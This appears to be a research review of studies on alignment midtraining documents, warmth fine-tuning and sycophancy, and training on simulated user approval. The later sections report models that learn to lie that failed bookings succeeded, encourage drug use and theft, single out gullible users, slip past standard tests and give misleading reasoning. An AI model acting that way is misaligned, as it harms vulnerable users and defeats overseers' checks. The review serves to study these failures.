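The team wrote the documents for the article questions, so a model could do well on those questions by recalling what the AI did in a nearly identical story. The textbook questions are a better test, though the same language model wrote both sets, in the same format and on overlapping subjects such as deception and the pursuit of power. On the textbook questions, aligned documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while misaligned documents throughout training didn't change it.

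Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction with admirable AI characters during midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these stories had much less effect than the targeted documents. They acknowledge that the main reason may be that the stories resembled the test less closely, although many of the stories' words also described plot and scenery. The targeted documents had little effect on broad personality traits such as extraversion. The results therefore show that documents can teach a model how an AI is expected to choose in a family of dilemmas, but they provide little evidence about how the model would act during a long task.

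The benefit of the aligned documents lasted through post-training, with a rate of 9% compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. It also lasted through further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. One reason may be that the post-training safety data dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and seldom with an AI seeking power or deceiving its developers, so it may not have changed how the models reply to prompts about those behaviors. Fine-tuning the models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice made all of them broadly misaligned, including the one trained with aligned documents. Adding aligned documents also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

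### When undesirable text helps later training

After post-training, the model whose pretraining included misaligned documents throughout picked the bad action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that early exposure to many examples of bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

They base this on *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reported a similar effect. Li and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They raised the share of 4chan from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step. An automatic tool then scored the toxicity of the models' responses to two sets of prompts, Toxigen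 and Real Toxicity Prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

When 10% of the training data came from 4chan, toxicity before any correction rose from 41 to 50 on Toxigen and from 31 to 46 on Real Toxicity Prompts. After direct preference optimisation, however, the model with 4chan data was less toxic, scoring 27 and 13 compared with 39 and 30 for the model trained only on clean text. With supervised fine-tuning instead, its advantage was only about 2 points on each test.

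Li and colleagues also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. Steering usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison has to account for this. With light steering, the 4chan model scored 16 on Toxigen and 20 on the other toxicity test. With medium steering, the clean model scored 28 and 20, and its predictions suffered more. When the team steered both models hard enough to raise their loss to about 2.85, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on Toxigen (8 against 20) but slightly more toxic on the other test (14 against 13).

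In Li and colleagues' explanation, concepts have to share directions inside a network because it has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent. They measure a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare pattern became less entangled as its share of the data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers detected toxic text from internal activity slightly more accurately when the model had been trained with 4chan. If toxicity has a direction largely to itself, later training can suppress it with less damage to everything else.

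The benefit under steering was greatest at about 10% and then declined, so the experiment doesn't support adding as much toxic text as possible. It also doesn't isolate the effect of toxicity, because 4chan posts differ from web pages in many other ways.

The same mechanism could explain the result for misaligned documents, but nobody has tested it there, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it well. When Tice and colleagues added misaligned documents only late in training, the models ended up worse than the unfiltered one after post-training, at 42% and 43%. Those models were also trained on fewer misaligned documents, so the comparison can't show whether the amount or the timing mattered. In the model trained on misaligned documents throughout, the misalignment rate had also dropped sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training, while the share of misaligned documents stayed the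 same. Tice and colleagues couldn't explain this drop. They trained only one model per condition, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gap.

### How easily later training overrides the documents

Other experiments found that the effects of such documents can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models with up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then learned to assign crews from 8,192 examples in which both principles lead to the same choice.

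With 190 million tokens of documents, the largest model generalised in line with the documents. When the principles conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time when trained on documents about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time when trained on documents about profit. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the assistant chose profit over the charter. After this change, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it only 13% of the time.

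Only 2% of the fine-tuning examples showed what to do when the principles conflict, and profit won in all of them. The result is less surprising given that a small share of the data can have a large influence if it is the only part that bears on a question. The change would be hard to notice in conversation, because the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples had a weaker effect. The largest model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. For a smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of these rules in the documents with general descriptions. Most of these results come from one run per condition.

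Later training can also erase the effect even when it doesn't contradict the documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on about 3,000 documents that associate AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a version trained on sample conversations scored 40%. The comparison favours the documents because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the conversations. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instructions.

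According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found in March 2026 that the effects of midtraining documents tend to disappear when a model learns to reason at length, while Anthropic researchers found in May that some improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. The effects that Tice and colleagues observed may therefore not persist under other post-training methods, including reinforcement learning, which they did not test.

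### Giving difficult languages more practice

Weighting languages carries less risk of teaching unwanted behaviour, because the weights mainly determine which languages the model practises more. Nguyen and colleagues apply their method after pretraining, and it favours the languages a model matches worst with English. Every few steps, the method scores each language by its average loss, plus a bonus that is larger for languages it has rarely sampled. It then samples languages with higher scores more often.

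With XLM-R, the small average gain over even sampling was uneven across languages. Accuracy rose from 53.1% with even sampling to 54.5% for rare languages missing from XLM-R's pretraining, but did not improve for rare languages it had already seen. Languages with a moderate amount of data did slightly worse after this training than without it, though the adaptive weights halved the drop in accuracy from 0.6 points to about 0.3. On four other models, the method's average was within 0.3 points of even sampling's, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

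The best weights may also change during training, as a language that is hard at first becomes easier. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a related method by learning the weights in advance and then keeping them fixed. The fixed weights did slightly worse than weights that kept adapting, although this comparison used only one run.

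## Fine-tuning on warm and emotional replies

Developers can also keep a set of conversations and change only the tone of the replies, for example to make a chatbot friendlier. Two studies published in 2026 did this with conversations from the same source but reached different conclusions about whether warmth itself makes a model less accurate.

### Making models warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 chats donated by ChatGPT users. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in these conversations to be more empathetic, validating and informal while leaving the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o itself.

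The researchers define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. They measured it by using GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how probable a reply is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how probable it is after ones such as "The stranger said". Replies score higher when they are more probable after the friendly phrases. Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. People also rated the trained models' replies as warmer than the original models' replies.

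### More errors, especially with sad users

The test questions had clear answers. There were 500 each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, plus 125 about conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. The MedQA questions come from medical exams, and the team reworded them as questions about a relative. The models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded.

Warm models made more errors on every test. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise, adjusted for model and task, was 7.43 points. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gave 5.2 points for disinformation and the same figures for the rest.

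The published abstract reports error increases of 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write "up to 30% less accurate" in the university's announcement. These figures describe the worse cases rather than the typical one. In the preprint, errors on plain questions rose by 15.1 points for Mistral-Small, 9.7 for Qwen, 4.8 for Llama 70B, 4.1 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for Llama 8B.

The team also added statements about the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot or the importance of the question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.43 points to 11.9. Ibrahim and colleagues now describe this as a 60% increase, but in the preprint they said the gap nearly doubled, because they used a baseline of 6.8. Admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points, while anger and happiness made no significant difference.

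The effect of sadness varied a lot between models. According to the preprint, it raised the gap from 9.7 to 20.8 points for Qwen and from almost nothing to 13.0 for Llama 8B, but lowered it from 15.1 to 9.2 for Mistral-Small and from 4.1 to 2.3 for GPT-4o. Sadness changed the original models' accuracy by less than 1.5 points. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) likewise reports changes of less than 2% when researchers added emotional statements to prompts. The sensitivity of Qwen and the two Llama models therefore seems to have come from the fine-tuning.

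### Agreement with false beliefs

In another set of prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. Warm models' error rates on these prompts were 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed emotion. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise this by saying that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs.

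Most of that gap existed without the false belief, because the warm models were already wrong more often. In the preprint, the gap was 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 points with one, so the belief accounts for about 3.4 points. For GPT-4o, adding a false belief to a plain question lowered the original model's accuracy by 2.4 points and the warm model's by 5.1. Only this extra loss counts as sycophancy under the definition in the earlier theorems.

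### Colder models and other controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the replies, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold replies to the same conversations. The cold replies were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. GPT-4o wrote them by removing the warmth from the warm replies, so a fact lost when the original replies were made warm would usually be missing from the cold ones too.

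The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. (The preprint reported around 90%, but it included cold versions of only Qwen and Llama 70B.) The GPT-4o comparison is less exact because the cold model needed a lower learning rate to keep training stable.

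The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

Refusals may have inflated the difference for the Llama models. The team excluded refusals from the error rates in every test except the disinformation one. In the preprint, the original Llama 70B refused 633 medical prompts and the cold version refused 710, but the warm version refused only 50. If the other versions refused the hardest questions, the warm version was scored on a harder set. Refusals can't explain the result for Qwen, which seldom refused medical prompts in any version and still showed a large effect.

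It isn't clear why warm replies would teach a model to make mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften hard truths to be kind, so models may learn from human text to associate warm wording with agreement. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured a related overlap between models' internal directions for warmth and for compliance with harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the overlap was high in Llama 3.1 8B but low in the Mistral and Qwen models. The warm Mistral and Qwen models had the largest rises in errors on plain questions, so this overlap is probably not the cause.

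### A control with the original tone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the damage came mainly from distribution shift, a mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the tasks used to test the model. ShareGPT contains long, varied conversations, while the tests consist mostly of single factual questions. They argue that separating the effect of this mismatch from the effect of warmth requires a model trained on the same conversations without changing their tone.

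They built a larger version of the dataset with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, each in three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, one used the same kind of warm rewriting, and one matched the tone to the subject: direct for facts and code, firm when correcting mistakes, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for personal problems. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version.

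The table shows changes from the untrained model in percentage points, and negative numbers mean worse scores. MASK, which supplied the disinformation questions in the first study, here measures whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs.

| Test | Llama, original tone | Llama, warm | Qwen3, original tone | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, original tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
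| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

Training on the original replies lowered factual accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen3 scored 4 points lower with the warm replies than with the originals, but DeepSeek scored 9 points higher. On MedQA, the difference was within a point for every model. Warmth therefore did no consistent additional harm in this experiment.

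The original-tone version is an imperfect control, though. Its replies came from the versions of ChatGPT available when people shared the chats, while GPT-4o, a later model, wrote the warm ones. Rewriting could have improved the replies in ways unrelated to tone, which would partly hide any harm caused by warmth. A neutral paraphrase by GPT-4o would have been a better comparison.

### A smaller dataset matched to the tests

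Shi and colleagues then built a dataset of 4,803 examples on the same subjects as the tests, including mathematics, medicine, safety and mental health. GPT-4o wrote one set of replies that were all warm and another whose tone depended on the subject. Most of the damage disappeared, even when all the replies were warm. Llama lost only 1 point on GSM8K and none on TruthfulQA or TriviaQA.

They attribute this to the closer match between training and testing. But the dataset was less than a third the size of the other, so the models had less training in which to forget anything. It also included examples from the GSM8K and MedQA training sets, which gave the models direct practice for those tests.

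The experiment also provides some of the best evidence against the claim in the paper's title. On MASK, the all-warm version did worse than the version with tone set by subject in all three models, by 15 points for Llama, 29 for Qwen3 and 7 for DeepSeek. Both versions used the same prompts, so a mismatch in subject matter can't explain the difference. MASK has only 125 questions, which makes the smallest gap unconvincing, but the Qwen3 gap is far too large to be explained by the sample of questions. Some of the difference may have arisen because the firm replies taught models to correct users, rather than because the warm replies taught them to mislead.

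### Do the cold models answer the objection?

The results of cold training mostly rule out ShareGPT's conversations alone as the reason Qwen 32B and Llama 70B became less accurate. Warm and cold training used the same conversations and settings, but only the warm replies consistently made these models less accurate.

However, comparing warm models with cold ones can't show how much of the gap is harm from warmth. Short, direct replies resemble good answers to factual questions, so cold training may have helped with the tests. In the preprint, Llama 70B gained 7.1 points on plain questions after cold training and lost 4.8 after warm training. Without a version trained in a neutral tone, nobody knows how ordinary fine-tuning on these conversations would have changed its score. The team also made no cold versions of Llama 8B or Mistral-Small, so the objection remains open for Llama 8B, the only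 model that both studies fine-tuned.

Shi and colleagues also trained their models much more heavily, which gives a model more opportunity to lose old skills. They made one pass through 15,870 conversations, almost five times as much material as the first team's two passes through 1,617, and used twice the learning rate that the first team used for its open models. In the first study, warm training lowered Llama 8B's score on GSM8K only from 77% to 75%. In the second, the same model scored 39% before any fine-tuning, probably because it was told to give a concise answer and a bare number, which discourages written working. Its 14-point loss may therefore reflect how it formats answers more than its mathematical ability.

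Prompting can test the effect of warmth without any training, so distribution shift can't affect the result. When Shi and colleagues instructed Llama 8B to be warm, its score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 73% to 62% on TriviaQA, although the marking required an exact match and may have penalised chattier wording. The same instruction raised Llama's GSM8K score from 39% to 65%, so the instruction's length and detail evidently mattered as well as its tone. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional subjects avoided the losses on all three factual tests. Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both studies found that warmth applied to everything can make factual answers worse.

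### Different tests of sycophancy and emotion

The studies measure different kinds of sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues counted how often a wrong suggestion from the user led to a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues used 900 multiple-choice questions about philosophy, politics and research on language technology, each with a profile of a user who holds an opinion. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it matched that opinion. Many of these questions have no correct answer, and a model might pick the user's view without being influenced by it.

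The second test also had almost no room to detect an increase, because Llama already chose the user's opinion 96.3% of the time before training. The rate was 95.8% after training on the original replies and 96.4% after training on the warm ones. These figures don't contradict the first study's finding about false beliefs. They also don't show that sycophancy in general resists instructions, although Shi and colleagues infer this because rates stayed above 77% under every prompt. In *FIGS* (2026), which scored newer assistants on 100 conversations, instructions to be accurate reduced sycophancy by 22 to 65 points.

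Shi and colleagues built a test called EMOFACT to measure how models respond to emotional users. They took 1,664 questions from ten existing tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, which gave 13,312 new prompts. With the added sentences, every version of Llama and DeepSeek tested scored 5 to 24 points higher for honesty on MASK. Accuracy on difficult medical questions fell in five of six cases. The largest drop, from 43% to 29%, was in Llama before any fine-tuning, because the model sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering.

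Warm training didn't consistently make models more sensitive to emotion on EMOFACT. On the difficult medical questions, emotional sentences lowered the warm Llama's score by 4 points and the untrained Llama's by 14. But the team ran EMOFACT only on the untrained models and those trained on the small matched dataset, not on any model trained on ShareGPT. They also didn't combine emotion with a wrong suggestion on factual questions, the combination that produced some of the largest gaps in the first study. EMOFACT therefore doesn't test the claim that warm training on ordinary conversations makes models less accurate with sad users.

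### What would decide between them

One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would train the same models, including some larger than 8 billion parameters, on four versions of the same conversations: ChatGPT's original replies, a neutral paraphrase by GPT-4o, a warm rewrite and a cold one. They would repeat each training run several times and ask the models free-text factual questions, with and without a wrong suggestion and with and without an expression of sadness.

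If the neutral paraphrase did as much damage as the warm rewrite, distribution shift would be the better explanation. If only the warm version made the model more likely to adopt the user's wrong answer, that would be strong evidence that warm replies were the cause, because general forgetting should also lower accuracy when the user suggests nothing. Raising the share of warm replies in the training data in steps would test for a dose-response effect. Shi and colleagues ran this kind of test only on prompts, using four instructions of increasing warmth. GPT-4o mini's score on GSM8K fell at every step, from 91.5% to 86.1%, while Llama 8B's showed no steady trend.

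### Weighting emotional conversations

Both studies rewrote replies, and neither sampled emotional conversations more often. Rewriting in effect gives the original reply a weight of zero and adds a new one, so it resembles weighting replies more than weighting prompts. Meta also selected by reply, but it trained on real replies that drew "love" reactions instead of rewriting them all.

Both teams weighted their sampling by type of request, drawing equal numbers of conversations from six categories so that no type would dominate. In Shi and colleagues' data, requests for advice went from 2.85% of the conversations to a sixth, so each was sampled nearly six times as often as in a uniform draw. The sorting relied on keywords such as "help me", so many of these requests may not have been emotional. Every version used the same balanced sample, so comparing them can't reveal the effect of the balancing.

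The closest experiment to upweighting emotional conversations is a small one in the same paper. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 emotional prompts, mainly rewarding empathy. The model's score for empathy in counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points and its GSM8K score did not change. They did only one run and did not train a comparison model on the same prompts with a different reward, so the lower scores could have come from the prompts, the reward or the training itself. No published experiment appears to have varied the share of emotional conversations while leaving their replies unchanged.

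## Experiments on what simulated and real users reward

In the fine-tuning studies, researchers chose agreeable replies for the training data. When a developer trains on people's approval, agreeable replies get more weight in training only if people reward them. The evidence that people reward them was fairly simple in 2023 and has become more mixed since.

### What people chose in comparison data

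In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which paid workers picked the more helpful of two chatbot replies. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these features. The model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

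The team then compared sycophantic replies with truthful ones on 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so these replies were unusually persuasive. The Claude 2 reward model scored them above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Human judges also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The judges couldn't look anything up, and the misconceptions weren't their own, so many of their errors probably came from failing to spot a falsehood rather than from liking to be agreed with.

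Agreement is often the right response, which the 2023 analysis of features didn't account for. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. Their data came from HH-RLHF, votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

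| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The workers who judged replies for HH-RLHF mostly rewarded agreement that the user deserved. Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. These voters were also judging replies to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest in that case. The difference between the two datasets fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that even deserved agreement could teach a model that agreeing is generally rewarded.

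*ELEPHANT* (2025) looked only at requests for personal advice, 1,404 of them from three other collections. The preferred replies were more emotionally validating and less directly worded than the rejected ones, but no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### Advice about personal conflicts

The strongest evidence that people like sycophantic advice comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science*. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the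 poster in 51% of these cases. In a third set of cases, which described harmful acts such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the user's conduct 47% of the time.

These rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. On the general advice questions, only 885 of 3,027 replies remained for the median model, so the rates don't describe a typical reply. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the findings held when they also counted implicit endorsement.

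The team then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with a model that was set up either to affirm or to criticise what they had done.

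On seven-point scales, people who got the affirming reply felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the written dilemmas and 1.04 in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. Making the reply warm and humanlike didn't significantly change these effects, so the harm came from what the reply endorsed rather than its tone.

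Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that the team compared on trust and likelihood of return, they also trusted the affirming model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they considered both kinds of model equally objective. The affirming replies often sounded neutral. When a user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, one model replied that this seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

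The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the appeal of affirmation from dislike of criticism. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so the ratings are more like a thumbs-up than a choice between two replies. Still, the experiments help fill a gap. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that none of the sycophancy tests they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophantic replies.

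A rating given straight after a chat also can't reflect what happens later, which is why Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should measure delayed outcomes such as regret. A developer training on the Stanford ratings would have learned that the participants liked the affirming model, but not that they had become less willing to apologise.

### Training on simulated approval

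The Stanford team didn't train a model on its participants' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what such training does, using simulated users in four settings:

- **Therapy-style chat.** The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or drug use, and rewards encouragement.
- **Booking.** The model tries to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and dislikes hearing about it.
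- **Advice on a risky action.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who try it have a good experience and then rate the conversation more highly.
- **Politics.** The user's question reveals their political views, and the user rewards agreement.

The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In each round, it talked to a new batch of simulated users, drawn from about 128,000 opening situations that another model had written. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The team treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and discarded the rest. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples without needing pairs of replies to the same prompt. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings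 stopped rising.

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some cases of risky advice. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and theft, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and endorsed extreme political views. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling medicine from the pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

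### When only a few users reward harm

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Most rewarded sound advice, while a minority, whom they call "gameable", rewarded encouragement. The model could also see notes describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

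Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller shares.

The exponential formula for reward helps explain this, although KTO optimises a somewhat different objective. The notes are part of the prompt, and the formula applies to each prompt separately, so the number of users with similar notes doesn't affect the result. Suppose the base model gives an encouraging reply 1% of the time, and gameable users score this reply 3 points above sound advice while everyone else scores it 3 points below. With an optimisation pressure of 2, training multiplies the odds of encouragement by e⁶, or about 403, for gameable users and divides them by 403 for everyone else. Gameable users then get encouragement 80% of the time, and the others almost never do.

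Averaged over all users, the rate rises only from 1% to 1.6%. A company that compared average behaviour in an A/B test could easily miss the change. The covariance theorem gives the right answer for each prompt, but that answer is hard to see in the average over prompts.

If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, encouragement would score 2.88 points below sound advice on average, and training would nearly eliminate it. The minority is therefore dangerous only when the model can recognise its members, and the smaller the minority, the clearer the signs have to be. Here, gains and losses are equal, so encouragement has the higher expected score only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a sign has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to make encouragement score higher. If half are, any sign that is more common among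 gameable users is enough.

Williams and colleagues also tested subtler signs of which users were gameable, but with half the users gameable. In one test, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. The results with 2% of users gameable relied on explicit notes about each user's character, so they don't show that a model could find such a small group from subtler signs.

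How examples were selected may also have given the minority extra influence. Only 6.25% of conversations became thumbs-ups. If a model pleased all the gameable users and they gave the highest ratings, these 2% of users would supply 32% of the positive examples.

### Attempts to prevent or detect it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The safety examples probably had little to do with the users and situations in which harm earned a reward.

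Filtering worked better, but not reliably. Before each update, GPT-4o mini removed the conversations it classified as harmful. The team tested filters based on a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These methods often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A filter gives the replies it catches a weight of zero, but training still favours the remaining replies that users like most. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful, apparently by generalising from borderline cases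 that had passed.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The team used a test of toxic language and two of the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, one with quiz questions and one asking for comments on a piece of work. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting largely intact. These tests contain no users with the telltale notes, so they never trigger the behaviour.

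An automated judge could detect the harmful replies in the therapy and political settings when given conversations like those used in training, but it often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. Usually only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

The team asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so reading it would give a misleading picture of the model's motives.

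### What simulated users cannot show

Williams and colleagues chose what the simulated users would reward, so their experiments show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are or whether real ones would reward such extreme replies. Some details were also artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed and risky actions that always turned out well. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback.

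Simulated users differ from real ones even in ordinary tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback, and the people made finer distinctions between good and bad aspects of a conversation. The loss of detail is a bigger concern for the training loop than the positive feedback, which alone might not distort it. The loop selects conversations by rank, so adding a point to every rating would not change the selection.

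*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The study also compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the worst match for speakers of African American and Indian English. A developer who trained on simulated approval could therefore underrepresent some groups without excluding anyone. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites further evidence that models playing users are predictable and cooperative. Real users might be harder to manipulate, or might reward things that no simulator would.

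### Newer models and real users

A more recent training experiment produced a much smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for 1,000 steps on scores from an automated judge. The judge's instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with playing them down. Randomly chosen values moved it in either direction. The results are compatible with those of the 2024 study because this judge scored general virtues, while the simulated users in that study rewarded specific harmful replies.

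The same team found that current models respond to information about the user even without training on that user's feedback. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

Most sycophancy may also begin before models are trained to win approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

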